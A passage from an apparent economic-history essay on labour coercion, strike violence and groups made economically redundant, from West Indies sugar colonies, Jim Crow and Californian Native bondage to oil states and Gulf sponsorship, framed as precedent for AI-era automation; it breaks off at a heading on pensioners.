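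Something like this happened in the West Indies. By 1913 the price of sugar had fallen to a quarter of its 1838 level, but wages had not fallen with it. Dippel and colleagues collected data on wages, exports and jailings in 14 colonies over these 76 years from the colonies' annual reports to London. They used sugar's share of exports to measure the planters' power, and tracked how wages and jailings changed in each colony as that share fell. Planters' decisions, such as importing indentured workers, might have affected both sugar and wages, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the part of sugar's decline that soil, climate and hurricanes could explain. They got almost the same results.

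The table gives their estimates for 1838–1913, with the wage effects converted from logarithms to percentages. The two wage effects multiply to give the total.

| What happened to sugar | Effect of lower sugar prices on wages | Effect of weaker planters on wages | Total change in wages | Change in jailings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It remained dominant, as in Barbados and Antigua | −21% | 0% | −21% | 0% |
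| It declined by about half of all exports, as in Trinidad | −21% | +27% | 0% | −29% |
| It disappeared, as in Grenada and the Virgin Islands | −21% | +55% | +22% | −54% |

The Virgin Islands were an extreme case. Hurricanes wrecked the plantations, and many planters abandoned their land instead of rebuilding. Former slaves began raising livestock on small plots. Within 20 years, wages there had risen about 2.7-fold relative to wages in Barbados, where planters went on growing sugar on all the available land.

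The jail figures are a rough measure of coercion because they cover all offences, although in Grenada two thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 involved legal coercion. Sugar's share of exports is also an imperfect measure of planters' power. Grenada's soil is excellent for cocoa, which would have improved workers' alternatives even if the courts had not changed. Dippel and colleagues find that less coercion of smallholders can statistically explain most of the rise in wages. Even if they overestimate this effect, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that workers do best when employers most want their labour.

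Planters' control of the law could also provoke violence. In 1865 a trespass case at Morant Bay in Jamaica led to a rebellion in which about 600 people died, most of them black Jamaicans killed by government forces. The following year the island's assembly abolished itself and Britain took direct control. Olivier (2018) finds that public investment then rose considerably, and argues that planters had held it down to keep wages low. But direct rule removed an elected body in which small farmers had been gaining influence. At one point as many as 38 per cent of its members had been black.

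### Black Codes, recruitment fines and leased convicts

Planters in the American South also tried to limit freed people's alternatives. In late 1865 and 1866, Southern states passed laws known as the Black Codes. Mississippi's code required black people to have written proof of a job each January and barred them from renting farmland outside towns. A worker who quit before the end of the year lost the wages he had earned, and anyone could arrest him and take him back. A person without work could be fined as a vagrant, and if he could not pay, the sheriff hired him out to someone who would pay the fine. Courts could bind black children to employers, with former owners getting first choice.

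Federal troops prevented the states from enforcing much of this. After the troops withdrew, many of the same rules returned in language that did not mention race. By then many black families were sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields a year at a time for a share of the crop.

Planters competed for each other's workers, as Russian lords had competed for peasants. Southern states responded with "enticement" laws, which made it a crime for an employer to hire someone already under contract. In 1885 Dan Ellington left a farm in Alabama four months before his contract ended and went to work for William Tarpley. The state's supreme court upheld Tarpley's conviction and ruled that not knowing about the contract was no defence. When John Bridges of North Carolina quit over his wages in 1911, his former employer followed him from job to job and threatened to take each new employer to court.

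Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, studied enticement fines because courts imposed them mainly on white landowners, who could afford to pay and were likely to be treated according to the law as written. Vagrancy laws were enforced much more selectively. In the work histories of 172 black farmers in one Arkansas county, doubling the average maximum fine, from $126 to $252, reduced a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from 17 to 12 per cent. The fine changed only twice in the period, so this evidence comes from few events. Across the South, a 10 per cent higher fine lowered farm wages by between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. The effect is small, but the wages were those of day labourers, whom the laws seldom covered.

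Historians disagree about how far such laws trapped people. W. E. B. Du Bois called the South "simply an armed camp for intimidating black folk", while Gavin Wright argued that the South was not a prison. Naidu's figures are consistent with both views. Sharecroppers did move, even when fines were high, but the fines made them less likely to be offered a better position.

The Thirteenth Amendment allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime, and Southern states rented prisoners, most of them black, to mines, railways and plantations in a brutal system known as convict leasing. Even people convicted of vagrancy or petty theft could be leased, so employers got workers without having to attract them with wages. A slaveholder lost money when a slave died, but a company could ask the state to replace a leased convict who died. In some years of the 1880s, more than one in ten of Mississippi's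 leased convicts died. Alabama, the last state to lease its prisoners to private companies, stopped in 1928.

### Voting rights under federal protection

Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government tried to remake the South, is a useful test of whether rights depend on employers' need for workers. Planters wanted black labour before, during and after Reconstruction. The main change was in whether the federal government would protect black voters.

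In 1867 Congress put ten Southern states under military rule and ordered them to let black men vote. More than 700,000 registered within a year, and they outnumbered white voters in five states. About 2,000 black men held public office during Reconstruction, including sixteen in Congress, and black members formed a majority in South Carolina's lower house. The new state governments repealed what was left of the Black Codes and opened public schools. Several gave farm workers a legal claim on the crop if their employer did not pay them.

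White opponents responded with organised violence, and its success depended largely on whether the federal government intervened. In 1871 President Ulysses Grant sent troops against the Ku Klux Klan in South Carolina. They arrested hundreds of men, and the Klan there collapsed. In 1875 armed white Democrats threatened and killed Republican voters in Mississippi, and Grant's administration decided not to send troops. Republicans won only seven votes in Yazoo County, which had a black majority. Cotton planters needed workers in both states, so demand for labour cannot explain the different outcomes.

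Federal protection had depended on Northern politics. Republicans wanted Southern votes and many believed in equal rights, but a depression that began in 1873 and scandals in Washington weakened their support. In 1877 President Rutherford Hayes stopped using troops to defend the last Republican governments in the South. Laws that had favoured workers soon changed, and landlords' claims on the crop generally came ahead of sharecroppers'.

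Black men in the South lost the vote in stages. Many still voted in the 1880s, despite fraud and intimidation. From 1890 Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules to exclude almost all of them, and Congress and the Supreme Court let these rules stand. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Planters still relied on black workers to pick their cotton, but those workers had no practical way to make the state honour their rights. No black Southerner sat in Congress between 1901 and 1973. By 1973 the federal government had begun to enforce voting rights again, and machines picked nearly all the cotton.

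## Violence against unions and when it stopped working

By the late nineteenth century, most industrial workers in Britain and the northern United States could quit without going to prison. One worker quitting did little harm to a large employer, who could usually find a replacement. In a strike, many workers stop at once but intend to keep their jobs, so the employer has to replace them, give way or wait for them to run out of money. American employers and officials often used force to break strikes, and more than a thousand people died.

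### What a strike withholds

A strike stops output only until the employer can get someone else to do the work. *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) argues that an employer has a reason to break a strike if hiring replacements costs less than the combined cost of lost production and meeting the strikers' demands.

American law let employers hire replacements for striking workers. *Labor Market Institutions in the Gilded Age of American Economic History* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2016) points out that strikers therefore had to keep replacements out themselves. Strikers used picket lines, social pressure and sometimes violence, and employers used force to get replacements past them.

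Easy replacement of workers and cheap force can substitute for each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose lost output and the strikers' demands would together cost an employer $50,000.

| Situation | Cost of replacements | Cost of guards to the employer | Total | Employer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled strikers, private guards | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 | Break the strike |
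| Skilled strikers, private guards | $35,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 | Settle |
| Skilled strikers, troops at public expense | $35,000 | $0 | $35,000 | Break the strike |

Skilled workers are safer in this example because they are harder to replace, but they lose that advantage if the state provides the force for free.

Employers also circulated blacklists of union activists, so that a man who lost his job for organising could not find another in his trade. They asked judges for injunctions, court orders that could ban picketing, boycotts and sympathy strikes, or even order strikers back to work. Anyone who disobeyed risked jail for contempt of court, so work under a back-to-work order was coerced labour. Naidu and Yuchtman found 586 labour injunction cases between 1877 and 1930 in legal databases that left out most local cases. Employers could rely on judges more than on sheriffs or governors,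 who had to worry more about re-election. It is less clear how much injunctions achieved. An earlier study by Janet Currie and Joseph Ferrie found that injunctions had no significant effect on the outcome of strikes, though it used a crude measure of where courts had issued them.

The evidence on replacement workers is stronger. Isaac and colleagues analysed 4,528 strikes in the north-east and Midwest between 1881 and 1886, using reports that federal agents compiled from interviews with employers and workers. Strikers won at least some of their demands 53 per cent of the time. Employers hired replacements in about 40 per cent of strikes, and doing so lowered the strikers' chance of success by about 33 percentage points. Union support raised it by about 14 points.

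Force also made replacement workers more effective. Employers in New York and Chicago used them about equally often, but they reduced a strike's chance of success by 35 points in New York and only 21 in Chicago. New York police clubbed strikers and escorted replacements through picket lines. Chicago's mayor, Carter Harrison, restrained the police, so crowds could persuade or frighten replacements away. The two cities also differed in other ways, and employers may have hired replacements mainly when a strike already looked weak, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the comparison suggests that a mayor could change strikers' odds considerably without changing strike law.

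### The death toll in American strikes

The sociologists Lipold and Isaac used their own count of strike deaths from 1870 to 1970 to study whether killing strikers weakened the American labour movement. They started from six earlier surveys and checked them against several dozen other histories. They then found 60 more deaths by searching five newspapers for reports of strikers killed. Where accounts conflicted, they generally took the lower figure unless there was strong evidence for a higher one.

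Lipold and Isaac counted 1,160 deaths, all but 31 of them between 1877 and 1947. Coal mining accounted for about a third and railways for nearly a fifth. Most strikes were peaceful, and even in the most violent decades, deaths rarely occurred in more than one strike in a hundred. They could identify the victim's role in about half the cases, and 64 per cent of these victims were strikers, organisers or sympathisers. Where they could identify the killers, 82 per cent were police, soldiers, company guards or others opposing the strikers.

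The true toll was higher, because families sometimes buried their dead without an official inquiry and some authorities may have concealed killings. The count also leaves out violence outside strikes. In 1919, for example, white mobs killed at least 200 black farm labourers around Elaine, Arkansas, after sharecroppers there tried to organise.

Lipold and Isaac found that as deaths accumulated, workers struck less often, especially for union recognition, and unions and the Socialist Party grew more slowly. These results come from yearly national figures, so other forms of repression in the same years might explain part of the effect. They still count against the idea that killing strikers usually strengthened their movement.

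### Homestead and Ludlow

The Carnegie steelworks at Homestead, near Pittsburgh, employed about 3,800 people in 1892. Only about 750 belonged to the union, and the chief executive, Henry Clay Frick, said his proposed pay cuts would affect just 325. Three thousand workers nevertheless voted for a plant-wide strike, partly because the less skilled feared their pay would be cut too. They kept watch on the plant around the clock. The town's elected head was a steelworker and union member, so the strikers had little to fear from local government.

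Frick had already asked the Pinkerton National Detective Agency, which hired out guards and strikebreakers, for 300 men. They arrived by barge on 6 July, fought the strikers for hours and surrendered. Lipold and Isaac put the death toll at eleven, including three Pinkertons.

After the private guards failed, Pennsylvania's governor sent in the National Guard, and the first troops arrived on 12 July. He was a Democrat with no obvious party reason to help the mill's Republican owners. According to the Battle of Homestead Foundation's *The Battle of Homestead Strike*, the company began hiring replacements a few days later and recruited enough to restart the mill. Hunger drove many of the lowest-paid strikers back to work, and in November the rest voted narrowly to end the strike. Juries acquitted the strikers tried for murder, but steel and other heavy industries had no recognised unions until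 the 1930s.

Coal miners in southern Colorado went on strike in September 1913, mainly for union recognition. The Rockefeller family controlled their largest employer. The mine owners evicted strikers from company housing, and many families moved into tent camps the union had set up. Colorado sent its National Guard but ran short of money to pay it, and by spring 1914, company guards had enlisted in some of the remaining units.

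On 20 April 1914 guardsmen fired on the camp at Ludlow with rifles and machine guns. Witnesses disagreed about who shot first. The gunfire killed five men and a boy, and two women and eleven children died when the tents burned. Armed miners then attacked mines across the region until President Woodrow Wilson sent federal troops. The dispute killed 74 people. The killings caused a national outcry, but the coal companies had found enough replacement workers to keep the mines running, and the union ended the strike in December without winning recognition. Colorado's miners could vote, but voting helped them little in counties where the companies dominated the sheriffs and local politics.

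### Flint

At General Motors in Flint, Michigan, strikers kept replacements out by staying inside the factories. On 30 December 1936, fewer than fifty people sat down on the production line at the Fisher Two body plant, according to EBSCO's *Flint Sit-Down Strike of 1936-1937*. Word spread that evening that the company was loading dies from the much larger Fisher One plant onto railway wagons, according to American Heritage's *Shut the Goddam Plant!* General Motors could have used the dies, which shaped steel into body panels, to continue production elsewhere. Workers occupied Fisher One as well.

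General Motors could not put a replacement at a machine that strikers were guarding, and trying to remove them by force might have wrecked the equipment. *Remembering the Flint Sit-Down Strike* (English, 2010) describes how the company turned off the heat and electricity and tried to stop food deliveries. On 11 January police attacked the Fisher Two plant with tear gas and bullets, and the strikers drove them off with fire hoses and car parts. On 1 February the strikers also seized an engine factory, Chevrolet No. 4. General Motors had made about 50,000 cars in December, but by early February it was making almost none.

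The union had planned to start the strike after New Year, when Frank Murphy would become governor, according to the encyclopedia article *Flint sit-down strike*. Murphy was a Democrat whom the unions had supported. After the January fighting he sent the National Guard, with orders to keep the peace and evict no one. According to Michigan Public (2012), this was largely because politicians knew that public opinion was shifting towards the union. Murphy also did not enforce a court order for the strikers to leave. By then the strikers had narrowed their demands to recognition of the United Automobile Workers, CBS News reports. On 11 February General Motors agreed to bargain with the union on behalf of its members in 17 plants.

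### Law, production chains or votes?

In 1935 Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, known as the Wagner Act, which gave most private-sector employees the right to organise, bargain collectively and strike. Employers could no longer legally dismiss people for joining a union or refuse to bargain with one that a majority of workers had chosen. A new federal board could hold union elections and order employers to comply. The act left out farm and domestic workers, who included a large share of black Southerners.

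The Wagner Act alone cannot explain the victory at Flint. Many employers ignored it until the Supreme Court upheld it in April 1937, two months after the strike ended, and the sit-down was in any case illegal. Police continued to kill strikers after the ruling. On 30 May, Chicago police fired on people marching towards a Republic Steel plant, killing ten. The strike against Republic and several other steel companies failed that summer.

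The organisation of production explains more. A few plants supplied parts for most of General Motors' cars, so a small number of strikers could stop the whole company. At Republic Steel the strikers were outside the gates, and the company kept some mills running. But strikers' ability to cause disruption could also provoke more force. Much of the economy depended on coal and railways, and more than half of all American strike deaths occurred in those two industries. When a railway strike spread across the country in 1877, the authorities called out 45,000 militia and 2,000 federal troops, and about 100 people died.

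Electoral politics best explains why General Motors could not get the same help. Industrial workers had been voting for decades, including at Homestead, but by 1936 unions had become an important source of votes and money for the Democrats. A massacre would have hurt Murphy politically. He also had a horror of bloodshed, and another Democrat might have acted differently, as Chicago's city government did a few months later. Stopping production was still essential, because General Motors could have waited the strikers out if it had been making cars as usual.

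The Wagner Act had more effect on later disputes. Workers could now win recognition through a ballot, and the share of strikes mainly about recognition fell from 23 per cent in 1877–1930 to 12 per cent in 1950–70. There were about twice as many strikes a year in 1950–70 as in 1914–30, but very few deaths, partly because workers had new rights and partly because the law restricted the tactics employers had fought hardest. The Supreme Court allowed employers to replace strikers permanently in 1938 and to dismiss sit-down strikers in 1939, and in 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act banned most sympathy action. The unionised share of private-sector workers peaked in the 1950s, by which time unions were also pressing for more social spending.

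### From Ådalen to Saltsjöbaden

In Sweden, soldiers shot protesting workers as late as 1931. An employer in the Ådalen valley had brought in strikebreakers to load wood pulp, and on 14 May several thousand people marched against them. The soldiers opened fire and killed five people. Courts jailed some of the protest's leaders, but the officers in command escaped punishment.

In 1938 Sweden's national federations of employers and unions signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden. They promised to negotiate before taking industrial action, to limit strikes and lockouts that would harm outsiders, and to deal jointly with disputes that threatened essential services. Employers kept most of their control over hiring and the organisation of work.

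The shootings were a scandal, but they do not explain the agreement. Employers had accepted workers' right to organise as early as 1906, and they relied far more on lockouts than on troops. A lockout could close a whole industry and drain the unions' funds without violence. Unions could also do serious damage, and Sweden lost more working days to disputes than most countries.

The main political change came in 1932, when the Social Democrats, who had close ties to the unions, took office. The sociologist Walter Korpi argued that employers then compromised because they could no longer expect the state to take their side. The political scientist Peter Swenson put more weight on what employers wanted. Export firms, for example, hoped that national bargaining would hold down wages in trades such as building, which faced no foreign competition. Swenson's argument helps to explain why employers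 found the settlement attractive, but Korpi's better explains why calling for troops was no longer a realistic alternative.

### Iquique and Marikana

Chile's government had no such ties to its nitrate workers. In December 1907 thousands of them left the desert mines for the port of Iquique to demand, among other things, wages in money of stable value instead of company tokens. Many were staying in a school with their families when the army fired on them with machine guns on 21 December. Estimates of the dead range from little more than a hundred to over two thousand. The survivors went back to work or left the region without winning their demands.

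Taxes on nitrate exports provided about half of the state's revenue, so it badly needed these workers and had a reason to end the strike quickly. Few of the strikers had any influence over the state. Chile allowed only literate men to vote, many strikers were Peruvian or Bolivian, and no governing party relied on their support. As in the sugar colonies and the cotton South, high demand for labour encouraged the use of force where workers had little political power.

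The strikers at Marikana in South Africa, by contrast, lived in a democracy where every adult citizen could vote. Platinum miners at Lonmin stopped work in August 2012 to demand 12,500 rand a month. Ten people died in the first days of the conflict, including two police officers and two security guards. On 16 August police shot and killed 34 strikers.

The vote gave the miners less protection than it might have because the governing African National Congress had little reason to fear losing office over one strike. It had a large national majority, and the established miners' union was its ally. The strikers had rejected that union's leadership and acted without it, so the government could treat them as a threat to public order and still count on the union's support.

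The miners stayed on strike for another month after the killings, until Lonmin agreed to raise pay by between 11 and 22 per cent. Lonmin could not easily replace thousands of experienced miners, and the shootings had made the strikers more determined. However, no general settlement followed, and in 2014 platinum miners struck again for five months. The rival unions had no common organisation, like the Swedish federations, that could bargain for all the miners and hold them to an agreement.

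### When a refusal could be ignored

Slaveholders used force to make particular people work. The troops at Homestead instead let replacements into the mill, so it could run without the strikers, who remained legally free to stay at home. Employers could disregard strikers' refusal to work when they could fill the jobs and the authorities would protect the replacements. Where replacements were scarce, as in the Chilean desert, breaking a strike meant using force against the strikers themselves. This could still succeed if the strikers had no political allies and could not hold out.

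The authorities were more willing to use force where they had little to lose by it, because strikers could not vote, the governing party could win without them, or an employer dominated local government. Even then, they needed police and soldiers who would obey. Naidu and Yuchtman note that American militias sometimes refused to fight strikers and joined them instead. Automated policing might remove this risk.

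## How people fared when their labour was not wanted

Planters, landlords and mill owners used force because they wanted somebody's labour. Even the owners at Homestead, who could do without the strikers, needed the men who replaced them. A group is redundant, by contrast, when elites lose nothing if it stops working. Native peoples facing settlers, farm workers facing cotton-picking machines, citizens of oil states and pensioners are closer to being redundant. Some did very badly and others did well, depending largely on what other leverage they had over the people in power.

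### Wanted for their land

In the cotton belt, elites wanted black people's labour but Native people's land. Wolfe (2013) argues in *The Settler Complex* that this contrast shaped how white Americans treated the two groups more generally. Enslaved people were valuable property, so their owners kept them alive. Native people "got in the way of settler expansion", so settlers tried to remove them by any means available. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the fate of colonised peoples as the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI.

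Rules about ancestry served the same interests. The child of an enslaved woman was a slave whoever the father was, which added to the owner's property. Native ancestry counted for less with each marriage to an outsider, which left fewer people with a claim to land. *Land, Labour, and Group Formation* (1990) uses the same contrast to explain why a shared racial identity formed much earlier among African Americans than among Native Americans.

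Settlers usually tried to make Native people work for them at first, but soon gave up. Many Native workers died of European diseases, and those who ran away could find help nearby. Settlers also did not want to depend on people they were trying to get rid of. According to Wolfe, settlers complained that Natives were unfit for work, but the real problem was that they were on their own land. The founder of New Orleans suggested exchanging local Native people for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean. He reasoned that the Natives could not escape from an island and the Africans would be afraid to run away in Louisiana.

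California is a hard test for Wolfe's contrast because settlers there wanted both land and labour. The gold rush of 1848 drew workers away from farms and ranches, and white farm labourers often earned more than four times what their counterparts in New York did. In *Unholy Traffic in Human Blood and Souls*, Madley (2014) reports that at least 20,000 Native Californians worked in bondage under American rule, although the state's constitution banned slavery.

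State law supplied many of these workers. Under an act of 1850, a resident could have a Native person arrested for loitering or begging. A court then hired the prisoner out, unpaid, to the highest bidder for up to four months, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2115* (2026). The lawyer Horace Bell recalled that Los Angeles vineyard owners paid one to three dollars for a week's labour. The worker received a third of this, usually in brandy, and was soon arrested for drunkenness and put up for sale again. Bell thought that few workers survived more than three years.

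The table compares these workers with enslaved people in the South.

| | Enslaved people in the South, 1850s | Native workers in bondage in California, 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | Hundreds of dollars, sometimes well over $1,000 | Rarely over $200, often under $50, or a few dollars for a week |
| Source of new workers | Almost entirely births | Raids, arrests and purchases from ranchers |
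| Employer's loss if a worker died | The full price of a slave | A small purchase price or the rest of a short hire |
| Change in population | Up from 3.2 million in 1850 to almost 4 million in 1860 | Down from perhaps 150,000 in 1845 to perhaps 35,000 in 1860, counting all Native Californians |

Replacements were so cheap that some employers treated Native workers as disposable. In 1849 the rancher Benjamin Kelsey took between 50 and 100 Native men to the goldfields. He sold the food supplies to other miners, fell ill and left the men to find their own way home. Most of them died.

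Forced labour was also a motive for killing. Raiders killed adults to take their children, whom they sold for $30 to $200 each. In 1861 the federal official George Hanson caught three men near Marysville with nine children aged three to ten. One of the men testified that the others had acted out of charity because the children's parents were dead, which he said he knew because "I killed some of them myself."

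Madley told Karlin in *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide* that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 Native Californians between 1846 and 1873. State legislators funded the killing by raising up to $1.51 million for militia expeditions, and the federal government later covered much of the cost. Some white miners approved of the killing because they saw ranchers' use of Native workers as unfair competition.

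Wolfe's contrast describes the outcome in California, but the reason differs slightly from his. Settlers there wanted Native people's labour very much. This demand gave the workers little protection because employers could replace them cheaply, as they could the South's leased convicts.

Native Californians had almost no other leverage over the settlers. At the constitutional convention of 1849, the chairman broke a tie to deny them the vote. The 1850 act barred courts from convicting a white man on a Native person's testimony, and an 1854 law banned the sale of guns to them. The US Senate refused to ratify treaties that would have reserved about 7.5 million acres for their use.

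Help for Native Californians came mainly from politics outside the state. California repealed its Native indenture laws in 1863, a few months after Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation, but did not repeal convict hiring until 1937. By 1870 immigration had raised the non-Native population above 550,000, and employers had less use for Native workers. Madley thinks this reduced opposition to ending forced labour. The end of forced labour did not restore Native Californians' land, and only about 30,000 of them were still alive. Their descendants still have limited influence over that land. Henshaw (2026) reports in *Tribes decry governor’s veto of two bills expanding tribal consultation, religious protections* that California's governor signed a formal apology in autumn 2026, then within days vetoed bills that would have given tribes more say over water projects and sacred sites.

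One of Wolfe's exceptions is the Australian cattle industry, which relied on Aboriginal workers for decades. Many lived on their ancestral land and worked for rations or very low pay. In 1966 an arbitration commission ruled that they should receive equal wages from December 1968. But the workers had no power to make anyone employ them at the new wage, and station owners then cut their workforces, partly by using more fences and helicopters. Many families had to move to settlements or camps outside towns.

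### Cotton machines and federal welfare

American cotton planters also stopped needing workers they had long relied on. Machines picked less than a tenth of the country's cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s.

Until then, planters had reason to keep their workers dependent, as Alston and Ferrie (1985) argue in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*. Supervising sharecroppers across scattered fields was expensive, so planters instead rewarded loyal workers with credit, medical care, help in court and protection from violence. Alston and Ferrie (1999) stress that workers valued this protection because they had no effective civil rights. The planters' political allies had taken those rights away.

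Public welfare threatened the arrangement, as an invented example shows. Suppose a planter's favours cost him $20 a year but are worth $50 to a family that has nobody else to turn to. The family will accept lower pay, or work harder unsupervised, to avoid losing them. If a federal programme provided $40 worth of the same help, the planter's favours would be worth only $10 to the family, less than they cost him. In the earlier model, welfare would improve the family's outside option.

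Landowners had the political power to prevent this. Most black Southerners could not vote, and Southern Democrats who kept winning re-election rose to chair important committees in Congress. The Social Security Act of 1935 left farm and domestic workers out of old-age and unemployment insurance. Southern members also helped remove a requirement that state payments to the elderly poor be high enough for "decency and health". Some states adjusted relief to fit the harvest. In 1943 Louisiana began refusing aid to mothers when there was work for them in the cotton fields.

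*Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) argues that mechanisation removed planters' economic reason for opposing welfare. Planters with machines gained little from workers' loyalty and might even prefer poor families to leave the county. Southern members of Congress then let federal welfare programmes expand in the 1960s.

The argument fits the broad timing but not every step. Congress began to bring regularly employed farm workers into old-age insurance in 1950, when people still picked most cotton by hand. Some historians also dispute the motive for leaving farm workers out in 1935. They point out that most of the excluded workers nationwide were white, that officials doubted they could collect contributions from small farms, and that other countries had begun with similar exclusions. Southern votes for welfare could also have ordinary political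 causes. In 1964 Southern Democrats supported food stamps in exchange for urban members' support for cotton and wheat subsidies. Planters' need for labour was probably one important reason for Southern resistance, especially to relief that people could claim during the harvest, but not the only one.

Workers also left the land for reasons other than machines. *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), by Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu, examines the Mississippi flood of 1927, which drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. Planters in Greenville, Mississippi, blocked the evacuation of black workers because they feared the workers would never come back. National Guardsmen kept the workers in camps on the levee, which they needed passes to leave. Many still left the region when they could.

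Hornbeck and Naidu compared counties flooded in 1927 with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. The black population of the flooded counties dropped immediately and did not recover. Over the following decades, landowners there invested more in machinery and larger farms than those in the dry counties. Workers left first, and machines replaced them later. Planters had used labour-intensive methods partly because they had so many poorly paid workers with few alternatives. The comparison shows that migration could cause mechanisation as well as result from it, but it does not show how many people left in the 1950s and 1960s because of the mechanical picker, which was not yet on sale in 1927.

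### Rights without work in Mississippi

Black Southerners gained the vote as machines reduced planters' need for their labour, which suggests that their rights did not depend on that need. About 7 per cent of Mississippi's black adults were registered to vote in 1964, and about 60 per cent were by 1967, after federal officials began registering them under the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

Black Southerners' main leverage was political. The civil rights movement organised boycotts, marches and court cases, often at great risk to the people taking part. Millions of black Southerners had moved to Northern cities, where they could vote and both parties wanted their support. Mechanisation may have made planters less determined to resist, but it cannot explain why the federal government acted.

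Mechanisation also made economic retaliation easier. In 1962, while activists were registering black voters in Leflore County, Mississippi, the county stopped distributing surplus federal food on which about 20,000 people depended. A county that needed those people for the next harvest would have had more reason to keep feeding them. In 1965 several hundred farm workers in the Mississippi Delta went on strike for $1.25 an hour. Planters evicted strikers and replaced them with machines, weedkiller and other workers, and the strike failed.

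Many of the people who stayed were extremely poor. When Congress extended the minimum wage to larger farms from February 1967, planters cut more jobs. Some counties had replaced free food with food stamps, which many families could not afford to buy. Senators who visited the Delta that April found children going hungry. The vote did not bring back the lost jobs, and it took years to produce much local power.

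Federal rights and money nevertheless improved some people's lives quickly. Hospitals had to desegregate to receive payments from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people that Congress created in 1965. Planters needed black families' labour no more than they had a few years earlier, but Douglas Almond, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone found that deaths among black infants in Mississippi then fell sharply, largely because more infants could get hospital treatment.

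The Southern case is only a partial test of redundancy, because people who lost farm work could look for jobs in Chicago or Detroit. Many found them, although factory work was becoming scarcer there too. Migration gave them an outside option and gave their relatives in the South political allies. Workers would have neither if employers everywhere stopped needing them at once.

### Why oil revenue may weaken citizens

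A rentier state gets most of its money from a source such as oil instead of from taxes on its people's work. According to rentier theory, rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes have less reason to bargain with them. Some writers on AI expect governments funded mainly by taxes on automated companies to behave similarly.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some evidence for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending can reduce demands for a say in government, oil money can pay for stronger security forces, and oil can make a country richer without moving people into the education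 and skilled jobs that often help them organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries might have been undemocratic for reasons that predated oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before it found oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. They generally found no such effect, and in some tests resource wealth was associated with more democracy.

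Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo's method assumed oil had the same effect for two centuries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and prices rose, so rulers had far more money to spend. When Andersen and Ross analysed the data by period, they found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after about 1980.

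The reply is persuasive because rentier theory is about money that governments control, and most governments did not control their oil revenue before 1980. But the period since then is short, and oil is not randomly distributed among countries. The evidence is stronger that oil helps existing dictatorships survive than that it destroys established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy with capable public administration when it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the revenue.

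Dictatorships also differ in how they treat people whose taxes they do not need. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell much more slowly, from 263 to 109, while the president's circle took most of the money.

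Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023) argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he came to power in 1970. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on its citizens in 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world. In both cases, people who were not needed as taxpayers still had influence over their rulers because they could threaten them. But rulers can also meet a threat with force, as Bahrain did in 2011 with help from Saudi troops.

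### Citizens and sponsored workers in the Gulf

Most working citizens in Kuwait and Qatar have government jobs, often with better pay and shorter hours than private employers offer. They also receive subsidised services and pay little or no income tax. Their governments could hire foreigners to do much of this work for less, so the jobs are partly a way of sharing oil money.

These benefits depend on citizenship, which rulers can withdraw. Kuwait's elected parliament was unusually strong for the region until the emir suspended it in May 2024. Since then the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their nationality, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage. Some lost jobs or benefits as a result. Those stripped of nationality could do little to resist, because there was no parliament or independent court to review the decisions.

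Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and both economies would stop without migrant workers. But employers can recruit replacements from South Asia and Africa, and governments can deport anyone who causes trouble. Under the strict form of the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, migrants need their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Workers who walk out can face arrest and deportation, so their labour is coerced.

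Letting migrants change employers can raise their pay. In 2011 the Emirates let many workers do so without their employer's permission once their contracts expired. Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that the earnings of workers already in the country rose by about 10 per cent after their contracts ended. More of them changed jobs and fewer went home. But companies hired fewer new migrants and paid them less. Workers still abroad had not gained the same bargaining power, and employers had less to gain from recruiting people who could later leave.

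Later reforms have been uneven. Before the 2022 World Cup, Qatar faced complaints from foreign unions and a case at the International Labour Organisation. In 2020 it let workers change jobs without their employer's consent, and in 2021 it introduced a minimum wage for all workers. Since 2021, Saudi Arabia has let many private-sector workers change jobs without consent after a year in a job, but the reform excluded domestic workers. In 2025 migrants there still generally needed an employer to stay in the country, so reports that year that Saudi Arabia had completely abolished sponsorship were exaggerated. In July 2025 Kuwait tightened its rules by requiring foreign private-sector workers to get their employer's approval before travelling abroad.

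Gulf citizens receive far more than the migrants whose labour their countries need. Migrants do much of the work, so the Gulf is not an example of a society without work. Its rulers can afford to be generous to citizens partly because they exclude most workers from the benefits.

### Pensioners who vote

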